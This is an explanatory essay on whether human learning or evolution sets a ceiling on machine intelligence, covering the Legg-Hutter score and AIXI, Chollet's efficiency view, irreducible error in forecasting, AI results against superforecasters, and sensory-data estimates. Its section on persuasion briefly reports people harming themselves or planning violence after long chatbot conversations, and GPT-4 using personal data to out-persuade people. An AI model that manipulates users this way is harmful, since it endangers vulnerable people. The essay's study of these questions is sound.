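# Does human-like learning, or evolution's record, set a ceiling on machine intelligence?

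## What it would mean for machine intelligence to have a ceiling

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform people at many separate tasks, and researchers disagree about how much further they can improve. A ceiling is a level of ability that a kind of system cannot pass, however much its builders enlarge or train it. There are two arguments for a ceiling at or near the human level.

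According to the experience argument, people learn about the world from what they see, hear and touch and from the results of their own actions, and they cannot learn more than this experience contains. A machine that learns from the same kind of experience, in the way people do, has the same limits. It will therefore end up about as able as a person, and a larger machine of the same type will do little better.

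Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve nervous systems, and the gains from further intelligence seem to have shrunk while the disadvantages grew. The peak-intelligence argument concludes from this that the human mind is already close to the highest level possible, for machines as well as animals. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* makes the boldest version of the claim. It argues that natural selection cannot act on intelligence beyond the level of human language, so nothing in the universe will ever be smarter than human-type minds.

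If either argument is sound, forecasters should expect progress to level off near human intelligence. After that, spending on bigger machines would make work of roughly human quality cheaper or faster. If both arguments fail, the human level is only one place on a long scale, and nothing about it would slow machines down as they passed it. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes the scale as a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, with human intelligence itself covering a range of values. Even if both arguments fail, machines might not surpass people. A shortage of money, energy or data could stop progress at any point, which might happen to be near the human level.

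### How current systems are made

Almost every leading AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum, after a simple transformation, to the next layer. The textbook Deep Learning with Python describes such models as big curves fitted to data. The weights set the shape of the curve, and training adjusts them until the curve fits.

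A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly so that the network would have given the actual next token a higher probability, and it repeats this step across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends.

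Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system, counted in arithmetic operations. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks the growth in compute into three factors. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the calculation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together, these give a factor of roughly 11, which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues round down to 10 and call growth in "effective compute". They stress that each estimate is uncertain. They also note that over the past year the later training stages, with their synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the compute they use.

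This recipe differs from the machine in the experience argument. A language model gets most of its initial abilities from text that people wrote, and while its weights are frozen it does not keep learning as a person does throughout life. A separate claim, the human-data ceiling, fits it better. This claim holds that a system trained on what people wrote or did cannot go beyond what people know. Different evidence would support or refute each claim. A robot that had never read a word could escape the human-data ceiling and still be subject to the limit in the experience argument.

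### Four things a ceiling could apply to

"Intelligence" covers several quantities, and a limit on one need not limit the others. Skill is how well a system performs a task. Learning efficiency is how much skill it gains from a given amount of experience (the AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this). Speed is how quickly it works. Collective output is what many copies of the system produce together, which matters for machines because, unlike trained people, they can be copied quickly.

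A ceiling on skill need not limit how efficiently a machine learns, how fast it acts or how many copies of it can run. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a world where skill has a definite limit, because a best strategy exists and no intelligence can behave more cleverly than that strategy. An attentive child can find it, and a machine cannot play better than that child. But the machine might learn the strategy from five games where the child needed fifty, or choose each move a million times faster, and a million copies of it could play on a million boards at once.

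Speed and skill are not entirely separate, because greater speed can sometimes improve skill. Walsh, adapting a remark by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, doubts that it helps much, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Hutter says the effect depends on whether the machine's surroundings speed up too. If they don't, the machine can reflect longer on each observation, which should lead to better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much it can extract from limited information, however long it reflects. If the machine and its whole environment speed up together, only the pace of events changes.

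Learning efficiency probably has its own ceiling. The online essay *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that mathematics limits how fast anything can learn, since a system has to build its inferences from data, one upon another. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how high the limit is. A reply, *on zero knowledge intelligence*, asks whether humans are at or near the ceiling on data efficiency. It also points out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which caps the built-in knowledge a newborn can bring to learning. A machine's builders could in principle give it that much built-in knowledge too.

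The economics alone would make copies important. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, even if no system got any smarter, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They apply the same reasoning to research. Sustaining the historical improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but starting 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher might take hours or weeks. The comparison assumes artificial researchers as capable as human ones, and it covers only the thinking part of research, not the time needed to run experiments.

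A group of equally intelligent individuals is not necessarily more intelligent than its members. Hutter grants that ant colonies and beehives seem cleverer than single ants and bees, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. More copies of a machine produce more when the work divides into independent pieces, but a million copies working on one game of tic-tac-toe produce no more than one copy would.

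### The Legg-Hutter score

To ask how close people are to a ceiling on general skill, one needs a scale that does not stop at people. The best-known proposal comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

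The Greek letter π (pi) stands for the agent, which can be anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The letter μ (mu) stands for an environment, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. A reward is a number the agent receives that measures how good its current situation is.

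One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and two heads are a quarter each. The best policy is therefore to always guess one, and even a perfect agent can expect to win only half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

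V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. This limit on reward keeps the sums finite. It also means Legg and Hutter don't have to choose how far ahead an agent should look, because each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

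K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The factor 2 to the minus K(μ) weights each environment, so every extra bit of program halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and the result, Υ (upsilon), is a number between 0 and 1.

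Narrow agents get low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a high reward in one rather complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so its Υ is very low. A crude program that only records which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher. Efficient learning also raises the score, since an agent has to discover the rules of each environment by acting in it. The score doesn't depend on how much compute an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend that choice by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

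### AIXI, the agent at the top

Hutter's earlier work defines AIXI, an agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then takes the action with the highest average future reward across those environments. The Legg-Hutter score averages reward over the same environments with the same weights, so no other agent can score higher than AIXI.

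AIXI can lose in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "Yes" wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might survive. AIXI is optimal on average, and no agent can be guaranteed more than that without knowing in advance which environment it is in.

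Nobody can build AIXI, for both logical and practical reasons. To find the shortest program that produces a given result, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they do. Some of them run forever, and no general procedure can tell which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls universal intelligence incomputable because of this difficulty, known as the halting problem. Even with a table of all the complexities, averaging over every possible future would take far too much computation.

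We can build only approximations of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach AIXI from below and are certain to improve with more compute, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each modest improvement. They think this suggests that intelligence, measured this way, rises continuously. In the theory, no level at or near the human one is special. The theory does set a ceiling on learning efficiency as well as on general skill, because AIXI's prediction method makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable sequences.

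Two flaws in the scale affect any claim about how close people are to its top. An environment's complexity depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure program length, and changing the machine can change how agents rank. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Two agents that do well in simple environments could therefore score nearly the same and still differ enormously in the complicated ones where science and politics happen. So a position near the top of the Υ scale would not by itself mean that there was little room left for improvement.

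### Where people stand below the bound

No one has measured a person's Υ. Legg and Hutter thought it might not be high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the signals of human sense organs. Five years later, Hutter asked whether people are so far below the bound that machines could rise beyond human comprehension. The other possibility he raised was that people are already close to it, so that machines with enormous compute, but with inputs and outputs as narrow as human ones, would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so.

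Hutter compares intelligence to skill at chess. Chess, like tic-tac-toe, has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. But chess has far too many lines for this to be feasible. He adds that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. Chess skill therefore has a ceiling in theory, but in practice players only get closer to it. Hutter suggests the same may be true of the real world, which is much richer than chess, with AIXI as the perfect player.

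Hutter suspects that people are far below the ceiling. Dogs are more intelligent than worms, not just faster, and people are likewise more intelligent than dogs. He knows of no good argument that this progression should end with people, even among biological minds. But behaviour that observers once dismissed as irrational has often turned out to be sensible once they identified the right goal, so perhaps people are near-optimal at pursuing what they want. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he writes. He also warns that a tiny numerical advantage near the ceiling might be decisive, as a split second can be in a race.

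All of this is extrapolation. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to whatever limit applies to minds, or that the limit is far above it. He notes that machines must obey physical limits such as the speed of light, and that complex systems may have other limits that nobody has derived from physics, such as the apparent limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in human social groups. A ceiling could also come from the process of improvement. If each generation of a system gains only half as much as the one before, the system can keep improving forever but never more than double its original intelligence. Walsh was arguing against the idea of runaway growth, but he still expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years of 2016.

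His even-handedness is the right response to the mere existence of a bound. AIXI shows that a highest score exists on one reasonable scale, but not how far people are from the best machine that physics permits. The experience argument and the peak-intelligence argument both depend on that distance being short, so they require separate support for that claim.

### Beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Because current models already exceed people in many respects, the researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at a good number of tasks from the start. A forecast that progress will "level off near people" is therefore about average performance across a broad range of tasks, and it allows for systems that far exceed people at some of them.

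Their definition of superintelligence (ASI) is much more demanding. An ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity, so a program that is superhuman only at Go doesn't qualify. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The gap between the two definitions is wide enough that a ceiling could lie well above any single person but below superintelligence.

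Genewein and colleagues judge a plateau at or near human intelligence "unlikely", at least for groups of AI systems. They base this mainly on what digital machines can do that brains cannot: take in several books in seconds, think faster on faster hardware, hold far more in working memory, copy themselves with everything they have learnt, and pool experience among the copies. All these advantages grow with compute. Most of them, however, concern speed and the output of many copies, so they are strong evidence against a human-level ceiling on what AI systems can do together, but rather weaker evidence against one on the skill of a single system. Genewein and colleagues allow for a ceiling on single systems. Their list of potential bottlenecks includes an inability to form new concepts from raw data, which might keep individual systems near the human level while groups went far beyond it. They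 think nobody can reliably forecast today where the ceiling will finally lie.

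## Whether people are already close to the best possible performance

The experience argument and the peak-intelligence argument are both based on how human intelligence arose. A simpler claim, which doesn't depend on that origin, is that many kinds of thinking have a best possible level of performance and people are already close to it, so no machine could do much better. If that were true, people would be close to the ceiling, as the other two arguments require.

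### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

The best-known version comes from François Chollet and depends on his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates intelligence from skill. A developer can raise a program's skill at chess by building in knowledge of the game or giving the program more practice, but neither shows how well it would perform at an unfamiliar game. Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. The measure covers a chosen range of tasks and gives more credit for tasks that differ more from what the system already knows. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that nobody could prepare them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

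In a series of social-media posts in March 2026, Chollet argued from this definition that intelligence has an optimum because it is a conversion ratio. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, with only marginal improvement possible once the ball is nearly round. He conceded that even smart individuals are not quite at the optimum. He also expected machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thought people could get most of the same benefits from external tools.

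AIXI's method of prediction sets a theoretical optimum for learning efficiency, but nobody has measured how far below it people are. People learn many things from very few examples, but this only shows how they compare with other existing learners. In 2019, Chollet wrote that there was no *a priori* reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

Chollet's earlier paper also gives reasons to doubt that people are close to optimal at every kind of task. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, a task that resembles finding one's way on foot. When the goal is the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. They are excellent at shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, much weaker in three and practically helpless in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved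 on the savanna and can still climb Everest, but could not survive in most of the universe. On this account, an optimum is always relative to a range of tasks, and people could be near it only for the tasks that suit them.

Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts that people learn with nearly optimal efficiency but objects to the point about external tools. A person can hold about seven items in mind at once. A notebook can store five hundred more, but its owner still has to compare them a few at a time and will miss any pattern that appears only across all five hundred. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. That shape depends on simultaneous interactions among a great many parts of the molecule, and researchers with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades before AlphaFold.

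AlphaFold learned from a large database of protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, so it is evidence about skill but little evidence about learning efficiency. Chollet could accept the example and keep his ratio. But even if no system could learn more efficiently than a person, one that learned as efficiently would still become far more skilled if it got a thousand times as much experience and could consider more of it at once.

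### Trade-offs between tasks

Another argument for a limit is that no mind can be best at everything. Nobody could breed an animal that multiplied faster than bacteria, tolerated heat better than those in deep-sea vents, and hunted better than a pack of orcas, because adapting to one way of life makes an organism worse at others. If the same holds for minds, a general superintelligence is impossible to build, even though it is easy to define, and specialists will always beat any general system at their own tasks.

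Supporters of this argument appeal to David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another. For example, suppose a program has seen two zeros and must guess the next digit. If every three-digit string of zeros and ones is equally likely, then 000 is as likely as 001, so any rule for guessing is right half the time. A rule can do better only if some strings are more common than others.

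Some learning algorithms do outperform others in the actual world. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the no-free-lunch theorem matters only where all data are equally likely, which does not seem to be true of our universe. In a completely random universe, no belief would be more likely to be right than any other, so intelligence would be useless to people and machines alike.

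Without the theorem, the argument can still rely on the looser idea that getting better at one task usually means getting worse at something else. That is often true of systems that are already as good as their resources allow. But people outperform lizards at an enormous variety of problems, so a mind can improve very broadly before such trade-offs limit it, and the argument doesn't show that people have reached that point. A machine also doesn't need to be perfect to be superintelligent. It could lose to a specialised program at every task and still outperform people at nearly all of them.

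### Universal reasoners

Some thinkers hold that people have already crossed the only threshold that matters. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything any mind could. A related argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person following fixed rules can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine can. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, says this is why some experts regard the human level as special. He adds that the thesis assumes a person with infinite resources, and that scholars still disagree about whether it can be proved.

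Most of what people mean by a difference in ability disappears if we assume infinite resources. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of a language model's calculation. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, would need more than 60,000 years. The person and the computer can compute the same functions, but only the computer can produce even one token within a human lifetime.

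Memory limits people in the same way, since the thesis assumes unlimited paper. Skill is also separate from universality, because being able to run any program does not mean having a good one. A cheap laptop is equally universal whether it runs a beginner's chess program or one that beats the world champion. So universality may rule out a machine whose ideas no person could ever follow, even with unlimited time and help, but it doesn't rule out one that reaches the same ideas as people a thousand years earlier. Yampolskiy similarly argues that some problems will remain unsolvable for any computer, but that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty, and a machine needs to solve only those to be superintelligent.

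### Irreducible error

Under a narrower version of the claim, from 2025, machines can surpass people at mathematics and coding, but people may already be close to the best possible performance on tasks such as finding patterns in sparse data and exercising judgement. A great mathematician, for example, gives no better advice on where to have lunch than any other bright person, and perhaps no machine will ever give much better. The proposed reason is that no reasoner can extract more information than the data contain, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present soon becomes a large error in predicting the future.

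The lunch example is weaker than it looks, because good advice about lunch depends mostly on the other person's tastes, which the mathematician doesn't know. A machine with a ten-year record of everything that person ate and enjoyed would have much more information. But the general idea is sound, and statisticians have a precise form of it called irreducible error. This is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the available data do not fully determine the outcome.

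Forecasts of yes-or-no events show how it works. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. Suppose that, on all the available evidence, an event has a probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says exactly 0.7 can expect a score of

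$$0.7\,(1-0.7)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$$

No other forecast has a lower expected score. A less accurate forecaster who says 0.6 can expect

$$0.7\,(1-0.6)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.6)^2 = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22$$

If the probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's mistake, which in this example are 0.21 and 0.01. Perfect judgement would improve the second forecaster's score by less than 5 per cent, and the two would be almost level on a chart of scores.

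The small difference can still be worth a lot. Imagine a market that prices the event at 0.6, so that a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. For someone who knows that the probability is 0.7, the stake that maximises long-run growth is a quarter of their money. A win then multiplies the money by 7/6 and a loss multiplies it by 3/4. The typical growth per bet, in natural logarithms, is

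$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.0216$$

Over 100 such bets this comes to 2.16, which multiplies the money by about 8.7. About one time in six, though, the bettor wins 65 or fewer bets and ends up with less money than they started with. The example assumes that the bets are independent and that the market never corrects its price, but it shows that a forecaster can score close to the limit and still achieve much less than the best possible forecaster would.

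Irreducible error also depends on the evidence available. Suppose a document in a foreign archive would reveal whether the probability of the event is 0.9 or 0.5, and that both are equally likely before anyone reads it. For a forecaster who reads it, the expected score falls from 0.21 to the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. That improvement is four times as large as the one from correcting a forecast of 0.6 to 0.7. A machine that reads more than people can therefore has a lower limit on its error than they do.

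### A prediction about political forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess. They attribute this to human slowness and expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess. In many other areas, they think irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit". They therefore predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

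*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, disputes the explanation based on speed. It says that human accuracy at predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90, and that speed had not been the obstacle. The example is a good reason not to infer from a human plateau that the remaining error is irreducible. But it doesn't show that political events are as predictable as proteins, whose shapes follow from physics and stay the same while researchers study them.

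Researchers can test the forecasting prediction directly. The human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record over many questions. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. The study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, so regular forecasters, at least, were far from the best possible performance.

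Until recently the best people were clearly ahead of the machines at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives October 2025 Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still led, but it projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

By July 2026 the best AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters on one benchmark, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are either dataset questions, which come from templates applied to economic, financial and other records, or market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and often concern unique events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from the company Cassi AI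 first. The system uses language models to break each question into smaller ones, search for recent information and combine several forecasts. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no identified AI system had done before.

Cassi's overall result had a p-value of 0.41. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore do not reveal a difference, but this does not show that there is none. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison also relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

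*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, raises a more basic objection. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen, so the model was doing little more than repeating them. If today's leading systems do the same, their accuracy comes largely from the people whose bets set the prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair for market questions. Copying is a less likely explanation for results on the dataset questions, which have no such price to copy. On those questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results, although the questions favour machines because looking up large amounts of data helps to answer them.

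### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on world events. In the summer of 2025 a bot combining Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news service came 37th of 551 entrants, but it was also 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. In the spring of 2026 people took the first two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer tournament, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. A bot won it on 5 September. AI systems also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reported.

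One tournament of fifty questions is weak evidence, because luck has a large effect on who wins. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten midway through the summer, and Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th by then. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such placings as "more like exhibition results" than those of strict head-to-head contests. He nevertheless thinks AI is now close to human performance, although a year earlier he argued that it wasn't.

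Trading profits are harder to interpret. A founder of Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk to reporters. Alexander also attributes much of the success to speed, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. So a fast trader can get rich without being more accurate than the best people on any given question.

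Speed can improve accuracy when it lets a system collect more evidence. For one question in a recent Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents of Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they have no time to do, and that a machine can simply do the analysis. If this is right, machines could overtake people without better judgement, by working from evidence that leaves less irreducible error.

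None of these results contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that their forecasting claim is already on the way to being false, because language models had passed the median member of the public and were closing in on superforecasters. But the prediction is about trained people, especially in teams, and AI could match them without contradicting it. A system that was overtaking them would also match them for a short time. The claim's wording makes it hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they might consider a lead of 0.01 in the Brier score negligible even if a trader would find it decisive. They also admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means stating probabilities that don't match how often events happen.

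The evidence so far also comes mostly from one kind of question. In his later post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander judges that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. Conditional questions, which matter most for policy, ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and researchers Alexander spoke to thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions.

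### How much room is left above the best forecasters

If people are already near the limit, AI scores should soon flatten at or slightly above the human level. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks they will. His study found that the markets' typical error was only 3 per cent smaller than that of simple statistical models for sport, and 6 per cent smaller for cinema takings. Perhaps the simple models had already captured nearly everything predictable.

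In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Alexander replies that the percentages look small because sport is hard to predict. In the American football data, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4, half as much as the records had. Leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes results less predictable. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis for games between winning and losing teams. The market's advantage over the win-loss model was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points against the model's 13.5.

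Politics seems to be more predictable than sport. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50 per cent. On Metaculus, the professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13, which gave them a score of about 0.12. Nobody can directly measure how much of that 0.12 is irreducible and how much is forecasting error, because nobody observes the true probability of a single election.

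Alexander tries to estimate by analogy how much better than the best human forecasters AI could become. He uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team, Samotsvety, scores 40 to 50, and a perfect record would score about 100. He then asks what score AI would finally reach if its lead over the best people matched some earlier advance. To illustrate each score, he imagines an event that happens after a market gave it a 50 per cent chance, and estimates the average probability that an AI with that score would have given.

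| Assumed size of AI's eventual lead | Highest AI score | AI's probability, with the market at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction market's lead over a simple statistical model | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety's lead over earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The lead of chess programs over top players | 85 | 62% |

These are rough guesses, and Alexander describes some of the figures behind them as napkin mathematics done with help from AI. The chess estimate is the least convincing because chess players can see the whole position, so all of their error is reducible, while much of a political forecaster's error is not. The two lower estimates are more plausible and suggest a modest but useful gain, like the one in the betting example. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70 per cent and expects the answer to be clear within two years.

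### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less direct. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised earlier tests for requiring too little of participants. In some, participants only said whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, a small sacrifice that people often make voluntarily. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a controlled experiment from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. Such debates measure changes of opinion, so they don't test a prediction about actions that require a real sacrifice.

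*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions people who harmed themselves or planned violence after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious, but without a comparison they can't show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a manipulative person would have been. To test this properly, researchers would have to try to talk people into doing themselves real harm, which no ethics committee should approve.

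## How much the senses supply and how much can be learned from it

According to the experience argument, people cannot learn more than their experience contains, so a machine with the same experience must stop about where they do. This follows only if people already learn most of what their experience can teach them. For that to be true, the senses would have to supply very little information, or supply it so slowly that a lifetime is too short to learn much more. Researchers have tried to estimate both the amount and the rate.

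### A four-year-old's eyes and a language model's text

The best-known estimate comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks and for years led AI research at Meta. In slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he compared the text that trains a language model with what a small child sees. He took a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. At 10 bytes a second per fibre, the nerves carry 20 megabytes a second:

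$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 20 \text{ MB/s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model, and passed the model's total after 300 waking hours.

LeCun has since changed both sides of the comparison. Training sets have grown to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens, which at 3 bytes each is close to 10¹⁴ bytes. He has also cut his estimate for the optic nerves to 2 megabytes a second, which lowers the child's total to about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports this newer version, in which the two totals are about equal. The lower estimate for the nerves accounts for most of the change in the ratio between them, so the comparison is accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

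LeCun states in the same slides that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, so he is not arguing for a ceiling. He thinks language models learn from too narrow a source. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that language has nothing to do with what animals learn. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he called for systems that learn from images, video, audio and scientific data and build a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. If LeCun is right, a machine that learned from sensory experience would have a richer source than today's chatbots.

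But bytes measure how much a channel carries, and much of what the optic nerves carry is repetition. One moment of a child's view of the kitchen is nearly the same as the next. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) summarises LeCun's answer, which is that a system that trains itself by predicting hidden parts of a scene from visible parts needs redundancy, because it can learn only if the two are related. The static on an untuned television has no redundancy, and nobody could learn anything from it except that it is static. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses video because it compresses well, but it also means that the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a child could learn.

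People born blind receive none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data and still grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, which is simpler evidence for the same point.

### Ten bits a second

A far lower figure comes from two biologists at the California Institute of Technology. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people use when they act, and arrived at about 10 bits a second. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.)

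Typing shows how they count. An expert types 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and they take a word to be five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Small differences in how hard a typist hits a key don't count, because they don't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters, which they can't predict.

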